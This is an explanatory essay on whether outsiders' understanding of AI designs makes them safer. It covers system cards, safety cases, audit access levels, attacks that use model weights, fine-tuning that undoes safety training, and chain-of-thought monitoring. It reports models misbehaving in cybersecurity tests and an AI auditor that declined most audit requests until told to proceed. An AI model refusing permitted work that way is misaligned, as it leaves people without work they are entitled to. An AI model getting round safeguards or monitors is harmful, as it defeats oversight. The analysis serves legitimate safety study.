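# Does making an AI system's design understandable to outsiders make it safer?

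## What it means for outsiders to understand an AI system's design

Companies that train large AI models usually release a new model with a long report on its abilities and safety tests. Some also publish arguments about how much danger their models pose, and a few let outside experts read unpublished material. Regulators, researchers and customers use this information to judge systems they did not build. Their ability to do this depends on the system's legibility, which is how well a competent outsider can understand its design, training and safety argument from what the developer provides.

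Calling an AI system "legible" could mean that outsiders understand its design, its training or the safety argument for releasing it. The design is the model's architecture, plus the filters, monitors and permissions around it. The training is the data and procedures that shaped the model's behaviour. The safety argument is the reasoning that leads from test results and safeguards to the conclusion that releasing the model is acceptable. A developer can disclose any one of these without the others, so the term says little unless it is clear which one is meant.

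How much outsiders can understand also depends on who they are. An auditor may have specialist skills and several weeks to study the system, while a regulator has to make a decision, perhaps with fewer specialists. A rival laboratory could reconstruct a training method from a few hints that most members of the public couldn't use, which is one reason developers withhold them.

How much an outsider needs to understand also depends on their purpose. Predicting a failure probably requires the most understanding. Checking a single claim requires less, and a regulator who understands little of the design can sometimes refuse a licence because the developer's argument has an obvious gap.

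Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It defines a public report as "significantly redacted" if the report omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Under this test, a safety researcher must be able to understand the safety argument well enough to agree or disagree with it. That is a fairly demanding standard, although Anthropic's own executives, board and oversight trust decide whether a report meets it.

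### Disclosure, interpretability and published weights

Disclosure is the release of information, whether or not anyone can understand or use it. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scores completeness and comprehension separately when it grades developers' public summaries of their training data. The lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) assesses a summary from Amazon and gives it 100 for completeness and about 67 for comprehension. This is one group's rubric applied to one document, but it shows that a developer can provide a complete summary that readers still can't fully understand.

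OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a smaller example. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a clarification about its alignment tests, including which ones it had built after training. This affects how to interpret a good score, because a test that existed during training may have influenced the training. Readers of the original version therefore had less information for interpreting the results.

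Interpretability is understanding what happens inside a trained model. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. The developer chooses an architecture, data and a training procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. A company can keep perfect records of its own choices and still not know why the model does what it does. This puts a ceiling on legibility, because a company cannot hand over understanding that it lacks. (Sometimes it lacks even the records, a problem that researchers call documentation debt.)

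Publishing the weights themselves might look like the most generous disclosure possible. The French company Mistral AI did this in December 2025 with a model called Mistral Large 3, and anyone may download it, run it, retrain it and look inside. A few facts about its making are public too: The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* gives its size, 675 billion parameters, and the roughly 3,000 Nvidia chips that trained it. But the entry for the model in a database of open AI systems, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, lists no information on the data for either stage of training, no training code and no paper. Mistral AI did say at launch that technical documentation was available to customers, so the model may be more legible to a paying company than to an academic. (Mistral has since published the weights of a larger successor,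 as it announced in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*.)

Writing for the index on the day Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) argued that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". This seems a little too strong. If the model does well on a public chemistry exam, an outsider who has the weights can rerun the exam and confirm the score. But the outsider cannot easily find out whether the exam questions were in the training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. So evaluation is possible, but some results are hard to interpret because Mistral has not disclosed what the training data contained.

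### The documents, and the audit

The model card is the oldest of the standard documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each model they release. The record covers what the model is, its intended uses, how well it performs for different groups of people, the data used to test it, and its known limits. They had fairly narrow systems in mind, and their two worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. The intended readers ranged from software developers to policymakers to people affected by the model's decisions, though *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of the training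 data, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Developers of the largest models now publish system cards, long documents devoted mostly to testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It reports evaluations in seven areas, including cyberattack skills, resistance to misuse and the model's tendency to deceive. The section on training data and process takes up less than a page and describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the previous generation, likewise listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, despite a lengthy system card. This is nearly the opposite of the arrangement for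 Mistral Large 3, since outsiders can read a great deal about how Claude behaves in tests but cannot examine the model's internals.

A system card accompanies one release, while a risk report assesses how much danger a developer's models pose overall, based on what they can do, how someone or something might cause harm with them, and the safeguards against that harm. Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The company redacts parts of the public version but must at least acknowledge each redaction. If a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and is significantly redacted, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly.

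In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic explained that it chose the term "risk report" because it was not claiming to have reduced risk to a level set in advance.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, with evidence behind each step, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The developer writes it before a big decision such as a release, a third party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the developer has to argue that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. In a safety case, the developer must explain why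 the test results are enough rather than only report them, which gives outsiders specific steps to challenge.

In an audit, an outsider investigates the system and reports the results to the developer, a regulator or the public. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific criteria. Outsiders can also review a developer's own argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public material from Anthropic to examine part of its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* restates the company's case and then concludes that the report does not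 adequately support it, which shows that an expert can understand an argument without accepting it.

### What an auditor gets to see

How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access, and the usual terms for kinds of access come from Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works on an input) and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people made the system and how they use it, including methods, source code, documents, data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. Intermediate forms include "grey-box" access, where auditors see some of the internals, and arrangements where they can run almost any analysis on the developer's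 servers but can't copy the weights.

Casper and colleagues illustrate black-box and white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor with black-box access can pose as a conservative in some conversations and a liberal in others, then compare the answers. This may turn up examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to detect the user's stated politics from the model's internal states. If the classifier fails, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics. One can extend the example to outside-the-box access, where the auditor would check the training records to see whether the people who rated the model's answers had rewarded agreement.

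In these terms, Mistral gave everyone white-box access to Large 3 but very little outside-the-box access. Anthropic gives the general public black-box access to Claude, plus whatever outside-the-box information its documents contain. Casper and colleagues count a model card as outside-the-box access, but consider it much less informative than full records of training and testing.

### From intelligible programs to neural networks

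People wanted AI they could follow before any of these documents were written. In her 1977 book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who used magic to set the brooms to work but didn't know how to stop them. One remedy she proposed was to make programs "intelligible and explicit", so that nobody had to dig through the code to find out what was going on.

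Some 35 years later, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* set out what Luke Muehlhauser took to be a common view among specialists. Muehlhauser was then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The view is roughly that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but only for the inputs that somebody tried. People who can also read the mechanism can look for contradictions among its rules, and can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets a written specification. Systems that reason with explicit logical statements allow this. Neural networks mostly do not, because an engineer can learn very little from their weights about why they gave a particular answer. Muehlhauser quotes a 2009 work by Nusser, which says that safety engineers distrust such networks even when they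 are highly accurate, since no one can show that they will perform well on every possible input. The practical conclusion was to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque ones more transparent.

Muehlhauser cautions that although a logical system with 200 rules may be easy to follow, one with 100,000 rules is not obviously easier to follow than a statistical model of similar size that people can at least query. He also cautions that some of a system's apparent transparency may come from the interface people use to inspect it, and that a proof of correctness is only as good as its author's foresight about the conditions in which the system will operate.

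Today's leading systems are neural networks, the kind that this view distrusted, and they are vastly larger than the ones its adherents had in mind. The mechanism Boden wanted people to be able to read is now mostly a file of numbers, so outsiders instead read accounts of how the developer trained the model, test results, and arguments based on those results. The old case for transparency was a case for mechanisms that people can inspect, so it does not automatically apply to these documents. Good records about a mechanism that nobody can fully inspect might provide some of the same assurance, or rather little of it.

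### Safety, knowledge and trust

Three outcomes can follow when outsiders understand a system better, and they are easy to confuse. The system may become safer, meaning less likely to do harm. People may judge more accurately how safe or unsafe it is. Or they may trust it more, and so be more willing to use it or let others use it.

In the 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", having previously rated it "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The new rating reflects a change in Anthropic's knowledge, and making the models safer would require further action, such as fixing a fault, restricting a use or delaying a release.

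Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list how deeper audits benefit developers. Audits can diagnose a problem more clearly, which makes it easier to repair, and a rigorous audit also adds credibility by creating the perception of a better system. Only the repair makes anyone safer. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. Downloads reflect people's willingness to use a model, so this finding is about perception and doesn't show whether the models did less harm.

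Outsiders can also come to trust a system more without knowing more about it. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. A regulator who approves a dangerous system because of a well-organised but mistaken argument increases trust in it and may well reduce safety. Evidence about legibility should therefore be used only to support claims about the outcome it measures, whether that is knowledge, trust or safety. An auditor who finds a hidden flaw adds to what people know, but this is evidence of greater safety only once the developer, or someone with power over the developer, acts on the finding and the risk falls.

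## Arguments for and against a safety effect

Anyone who argues that legibility makes AI systems safer has to explain who will act differently once outsiders understand the system. It could be the outside experts, the system's builders, the company's managers, or regulators and rival companies. There is a reasonable argument for each, but each argument rests on an assumption that could easily be false.

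### How legibility could make a system safer

The most familiar argument is that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, points out in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that one person can test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second person can then quickly find several bugs in it. Testers concentrate on the cases that interest them or suit their equipment, so each one leaves different gaps. Anderson adds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the competitors and research students who attack a product after its release.

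This argument assumes that competent outsiders will look and that their blind spots differ from the insiders', but neither is guaranteed. Anderson notes that confidence in a component should depend on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that volunteers seldom want to examine the boring parts. A company can publish a 200-page system card and no outsider may check parts of it.

Explaining a system may also lead its builders to notice flaws. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with safety-critical software and count this among the main purposes of a safety argument. In the method they recommend, the smaller claims at each step must together entail the larger one. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a filter catches dangerous requests in every language the model supports. The developer must cite tests in each language, and may discover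 only then that nobody tested Swahili. Anderson describes a similar effect on programmers, who may write more carefully if they know other people will read their code.

This argument assumes that the people who write the explanation can still change the system. If a communications team writes the document in the week before launch, the engineers will probably learn nothing from it. It is also unclear why the readers need to be outsiders, since a company could require the same explanation for internal use. Perhaps people explain things more thoroughly to readers who don't already agree with them.

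Third, exposure may give a company a reason to fix flaws it would otherwise tolerate. Anderson's research group had long dealt with security vendors who kept quiet about bugs and released fixes only when forced to, for example by television coverage. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give an example from social media. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or abandon it. That seems plausible, because the weighting was a single number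 that an outsider could have questioned, but it is still a guess about what Facebook would have done.

Exposing a flaw works only if it hurts the company and the company can repair the flaw. Anderson gives two cases where it didn't work. In one, a vendor spent the whole grace period before publication arguing internally about which department was to blame. In the other, vendors assured customers that the published attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing.

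Finally, regulators and rivals could make better-informed decisions. A regulator who can follow a safety argument can refuse permission when the argument fails, which prevents harm even if nobody repairs the system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that organisations that deploy a system also need to know why and in what conditions it is supposed to be safe, so that they don't use it in others. A rival laboratory could copy a safeguard that works. All this assumes that these people have the power to act on what they learn and want to use it for safety. A rival may be more interested in catching up.

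### What attackers learn

The details that help a reviewer find a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. In 2002 Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions about how testing improves software, the two effects cancel out.

In Anderson's model, the chance that a system fails on the next attempt is roughly K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K reflects the initial quality of the code. Suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. For a given amount of effective testing, an attacker is then λ times less likely to hit a bug on any one attempt. But secrecy also hinders the testers, so t hours of their work achieve only as much as t/λ hours would with an open design. The attacker's chance of success is therefore K/(λ × t/λ), or K/t, the same as with an open design.

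The proof assumes that the system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions. The theorem is useful because it shows that we should look for reasons to prefer openness or secrecy in the conditions that real systems fail to meet. For AI, the most doubtful condition is probably that developers fix bugs immediately.

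Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing a software vulnerability often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had some warning, because the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

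Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that the weaknesses AI can exploit are often hard to fix, like those in physical locks. For example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can fix people's habit of recognising others by their voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it themselves.

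This conclusion concerns research that people could misuse, such as a program for generating fake news, and it doesn't apply directly to safety documents. A table of test scores helps an attacker much less than working code does. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards is closer to the master-key case, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

Controlled disclosure is the best reply because it avoids most of the danger from attackers. A developer can show selected reviewers the exact safeguards and the tests that the model failed, while giving the public only the conclusions. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could circulate some knowledge and tools only within the scientific community. Cen and Alur describe several levels of access that a developer could grant, partly because very broad access could let bad actors exploit weaknesses.

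Controlled disclosure, in which only selected reviewers see the design, gives up some of the benefits of legibility. A handful of reviewers will have fewer kinds of expertise than the whole research community, and a company that chooses its own reviewers may choose agreeable ones. If the reviewers must keep their findings confidential, the company also has less reason to fear embarrassment. Controlled disclosure therefore preserves the search for flaws better than it preserves the pressure to fix them.

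### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key, a piece of secret information that users can change. Applied to AI, this rule suggests that a safeguard is weak if it works only while attackers don't know about it. Publishing the design of a good safeguard should therefore do little to help attackers, and it lets other experts check that the safeguard is good.

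Anderson describes a case that shows why cryptographers distrust obscurity. For about 20 years, banks protected customers' cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had studied. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had hidden the weaknesses without removing them. The case is also awkward for advocates of openness, because publishing the attacks presumably did not make the banks immediately safer.

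The principle is only an analogy for trained models, because their design does not determine their behaviour as a cipher's does. A cipher's design determines exactly what it will do with a given key and message, so experts who study the design are studying the cipher itself. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The same is true of a training procedure or an architecture. An expert who has read everything about how a developer made a model must still test that model.

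The other difference is that a model has no equivalent of a cipher's key, which users can replace to restore security if it leaks. If attackers learn a prompt that overrides a model's safety training, the developer can add a filter or train the model further, but cannot easily tell whether a slightly different prompt will still work.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful for testing any safeguard, because it prompts developers to ask whether the safeguard would hold if attackers had read a full description of it. Kerckhoffs told designers to *assume* that the enemy knows the system, and a developer can put that question to a few trusted reviewers without making the design public.

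### Costs to testing, judgement and capability

Even if no attacker reads the documents, publishing a safety test can make it less informative, because developers can train their models to pass it. Shevlane and Dafoe report a related problem with Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news and help people detect it. When the researchers removed the articles that their detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to learn from. Something similar could happen, without bad intent, if a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes a well-known safety test, because the adjustments would remove the behaviour that the test catches and leave the rest.

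A developer can avoid much of this by publishing what a test measures and how the model scored, while withholding the questions. Reviewers can also write new questions. The public then has to trust someone else's judgment of the hidden test's quality, which makes the evaluation less transparent, but probably does less harm than using a test that no longer measures anything.

Explaining a model's safety tests also takes time, and the people best able to do it are often the ones who run the tests, which leaves them less time for testing. Openness can create other work too. Anderson observes that if a vendor gave its outside testers the source code, they would find bugs more efficiently, and the vendor's staff would have to fix many more of them before the product reached the same reliability as before.

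Bloomfield and Rushby propose automation. They took part in an American defence research programme that funded tools for updating a safety argument with new evidence as the system changes. They think the programme showed that much more automation is feasible, although some of the tools are immature. They also expect language models to help translate claims into formal logic. This should save time, but if builders notice flaws because they have to struggle through the explanation, they may miss those flaws when a tool makes it easier.

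A clear document can also create the false confidence that critics of safety cases fear. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of safety arguments. Their remedy is to include "defeaters" in the argument, which are doubts that, if true, would invalidate one of its steps. Before a safety case is finished, its writers must either refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted doubts on file so that evaluators can see whether somebody has already considered their own. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is not safe. These remedies depend on somebody thinking of the right doubts, and an outsider has less reason than the developer to stop looking for them.

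The last objection is that a system simple enough to explain may be less capable. MIRI's post on transparency quotes Nusser as saying that decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well than neural networks. Lower capability can itself be a safety problem. For example, a medical system that doctors can understand may not be the safer choice if it misses more tumours.

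One reply is that most of what outsiders need, such as training records and a written safety argument, does not require a simpler model. Another is that only the parts that safety depends on need to be simple. The MIRI post cites a software project often held up as a major success for mathematical verification, in which engineers had applied the technique to only about a tenth of the system.

For today's models, the trade-off between performance and understandability arises mainly over written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before answering, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that developers who read this reasoning have a chance to spot a model's intention to misbehave. It warns that this opportunity may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues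 more firmly that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. A developer who agrees with either still has to decide how much performance to give up, and may lose customers to a rival who gives up none.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a new system has 20 serious flaws and the developer's internal review misses 30% of them, which leaves 6. The developer then explains the system to outside experts, who find a third of the remaining flaws, or 2. The developer fixes half of those, or 1, so 5 remain.

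Writing for outsiders might change how many flaws internal reviewers miss. They might miss 35% if the writing takes time from testing, or only 25% if it helps the writers notice flaws. The table shows the results, and all of its figures are illustrative averages.

| Scenario | Left after internal review | Found by outsiders | Fixed after outside review | Remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No outside review | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
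| Outside review, with no effect on internal review | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Writing takes time from testing | 7 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 5.83 |
| Writing exposes flaws | 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 4.17 |

With these numbers, outside review helps in every case, but only slightly when the writing takes time from testing. The internal miss rate would have to rise above 36% for the system to end up with more flaws than it would have without outside review.

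The most important figure is the share of remaining flaws that outsiders find, which is one third. It counts only flaws that the insiders missed, so even brilliant reviewers contribute nothing if they find the same flaws as the internal team.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the mathematics of this. Let *a* be the chance that one review misses a particular flaw, and *b* the chance that a second review misses it. Both vary from flaw to flaw, because some flaws are harder to find than others. If the reviewers work separately, then for a flaw picked at random:

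chance that both reviews miss it = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

If the flaws that are hard for one review to find tend to be hard for the other, the covariance is positive, and the second review catches fewer of the first one's misses than its overall success rate would suggest. This always happens when a team repeats its own review, unless every flaw is equally hard to find. If each review is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative, and the pair catches more flaws than two unrelated reviews would.

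The effect can be large. Suppose that insiders miss 10% of ten easy flaws and 50% of ten hard ones, which again leaves 6, and that outsiders reviewing the system from scratch would find half of all 20. If the outsiders find the same flaws hard as the insiders do, catching 75% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, they will find 2 of the remaining 6, as in the main example. If they are equally good at both kinds, they will find 3. If they instead catch 25% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones, they will find 4. With the same overall skill, they make twice as many useful discoveries in the last case as in the first, and if the company fixes half of the flaws they find, 4 flaws remain instead of 5.

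Overlap can even determine whether legibility does good or harm. When writing takes time from testing, internal review leaves 7 flaws, and the outsiders must find 2 of them to bring the total back to 6. If they find only 1, the system ends up with 6.5 flaws on average, and the developer would have done better to write nothing and keep testing. This is a reason to choose reviewers whose training and methods differ from the developer's, since former colleagues of the internal team may be excellent reviewers and still miss the same flaws.

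Flaws differ in importance, but the example treats them all as equal. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a review can be good at finding minor faults and do little for reliability. The example also assumes that flaws are few enough for each repair to matter. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each turning up about once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker can expect to find one of them within about 1,000 hours, but a defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug. If there are this many ways to get past a model's safeguards, fixing a few of them will make little difference, however good the reviewers are.

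### Systems that nobody understands

Even complete documentation cannot give outsiders an understanding of the model that its developer lacks. An outsider with the data, code, training records, weights and enough computing power could repeat the training and perhaps obtain a very similar model, yet still not know what it will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why this is a serious safety problem. Engineers justify confidence in a flight control system largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for behaviour that a model has learned. Assessors rely instead on random testing and on red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods "deliver very low confidence" when the standard is around one failure per billion hours. Anderson cites a rule of thumb that a large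 system needs at least as many hours of testing as it should run between failures, which here means a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Developers can shorten the wait by running many copies of a model at once, but the tests must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

Models' written reasoning helps outsiders somewhat, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

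Engineers may be able to make a system safe without understanding the model at its centre. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an opaque component with guards, which are simpler programs that check what it does and block anything dangerous. Engineers can justify much more confidence in a guard than in the component, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. Nuclear engineers already do something like this when they judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow. Some safety arguments need even less detail. A civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not hold enough fissile material, and an outsider can check that without understanding the rest of the plant.

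An AI company could make a comparable argument about a model that handles invoices. If the surrounding software requires a person to approve every payment, an outsider can confirm from the design that the model cannot send money by itself. Legibility could improve safety here even though the model itself remains opaque, because a reviewer might find a way around the approval step that the company could then fix. This approach works only for harms that the surrounding software can detect. No simple program can reliably tell good medical advice from subtly wrong advice, so outsiders still have to judge the model by its test results for harms of that kind.

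## Experiments on what auditors and engineers find when they are told more

Casper and colleagues claim that auditors can scrutinise an AI system much more thoroughly if they can examine the model's internals (white-box access) or information about its development and use (outside-the-box access) than if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. If so, a company that lets outsiders only test the finished model keeps them from finding some of its flaws. Researchers can check the claim by giving auditors different amounts of information and comparing what they find.

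### Why more access should help

An auditor with black-box access learns only how the system responds to the inputs that someone tries, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Casper and colleagues add that such an auditor cannot study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor cannot directly tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

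White-box access helps most obviously in the search for inputs that make a model fail. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use this to improve an attack step by step. Without the weights, the auditor has to guess, or estimate the same quantity from many queries. The calculation works so well for image models that white-box attacks dominate that field. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including handwritten prompts. They think auditors still need both approaches because the two find different failures. Black-box attacks often read like ordinary language, whereas a search that uses the weights can produce apparent gibberish that no person would think of typing.

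An auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

Outside-the-box access mainly helps auditors decide where to look. If the records show that the people who supplied the training data were unrepresentative, an auditor can test for the biases that group was likely to introduce. The developer's results show which areas it has already tested. Auditors can also find problems in the training data itself. Researchers who searched some widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

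These reasons are plausible, and published experiments with particular techniques support many of them. But Casper and colleagues argue from the literature. They did not run an experiment that gave the weights to one group of auditors, withheld them from another, and counted the flaws each group found. A technique that requires the weights can work well and still add little to what a competent auditor would have found without it.

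### An audit through queries alone

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested how much an auditor can find with black-box access. The auditor was an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It examined 32 small models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 pieces of information, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient is conscious.

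Liu and Yang built the models from the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries during the 1990s. They used four types of model, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, and trained one of each type for each of two outcomes, which gave them eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, making 24 flawed models.

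Some of the flaws made a model underestimate the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. Others reversed a known risk factor, so that a drowsy patient appeared to be in less danger than an alert one. The rest added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69. The jumps and the subgroup errors were large enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 73% or 27%.

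Astra could write code to send a model data on invented patients and receive its predictions, but it could not see the model's internals. Its instructions didn't mention planted flaws, but they described three types of problem to report, which matched the three types of planted flaw. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules in advance and had a program apply them. Astra audited each model three times, typically taking about 16 minutes.

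Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the more accurate count is 23 of 24 models, for which Liu and Yang give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first.

A conventional script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose also found all 24 flaws through queries alone. They point out that the comparison was uneven, because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Still, the script's success fits the case for outside-the-box access fairly well, because an auditor who knows what sort of mistake to expect may be able to find it with a simple tool.

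The trouble with Astra's audits was the number of other problems it reported. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed the check they had specified in advance. They had expected no more than 10% to fail. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
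| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

So most of the reported problems that failed the check were real irregularities, but too small for the check to count. Someone would still have to sort through them all. Astra also reported more problems in the clean models (about 17 per run) than in the flawed ones (10 per run), perhaps because a large flaw led it to overlook small ones. For clean models, the problem it listed first passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. A regulator who did not already know whether a model was sound could not safely conclude from one of these reports that it was faulty. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each reported problem on the model before a person reads the report, which requires only more queries to the model.

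Astra also had to write a formula that reproduced each model's predictions. Its formulas had an average R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's simpler formulas. But an outsider could have a description this accurate and still not understand the model. Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take one in at a glance.

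An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established risk factors, and only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of pairs of factors picked at random.

### Whether the weights helped

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks, this time giving Astra their weights. Its descriptions were barely more faithful, with an R² of 0.951 compared with 0.947 without the weights. Astra described neural networks less accurately than any other type of model, so its descriptions had some room to improve. But neither network contained a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights would have helped Astra find one.

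*Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by Liu and Yang, provides a little evidence on that question. It used simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that were missing many deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated the risk for this group, about 4% of the patients. When Astra could run calculations, it found the bias in all six attempts, and Liu and Yang report that it audited as well through queries as with the weights. This supports their view that access to the weights didn't matter, but the evidence comes from only one flawed network.

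Giving Astra a calculation tool made a much larger difference. When it read the raw weights without tools, it recovered the relationships that Liu and Yang had planted in networks of 353 weights, but became unreliable at 3,457. With the tool, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

The instructions given to Astra also affected the results. Working without tools under a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often on the grounds that the question was too imprecise to have an answer. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, and it declined none of 24 requests. An outsider who saw only the first results might have blamed the refusals on the lack of access.

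### Why frontier models may be different

A model with 25 inputs is unusually easy to explore from the outside. An auditor can vary each input in turn and then try all 300 pairs. A chatbot accepts any text, and even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10^40 ten-word strings are possible. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

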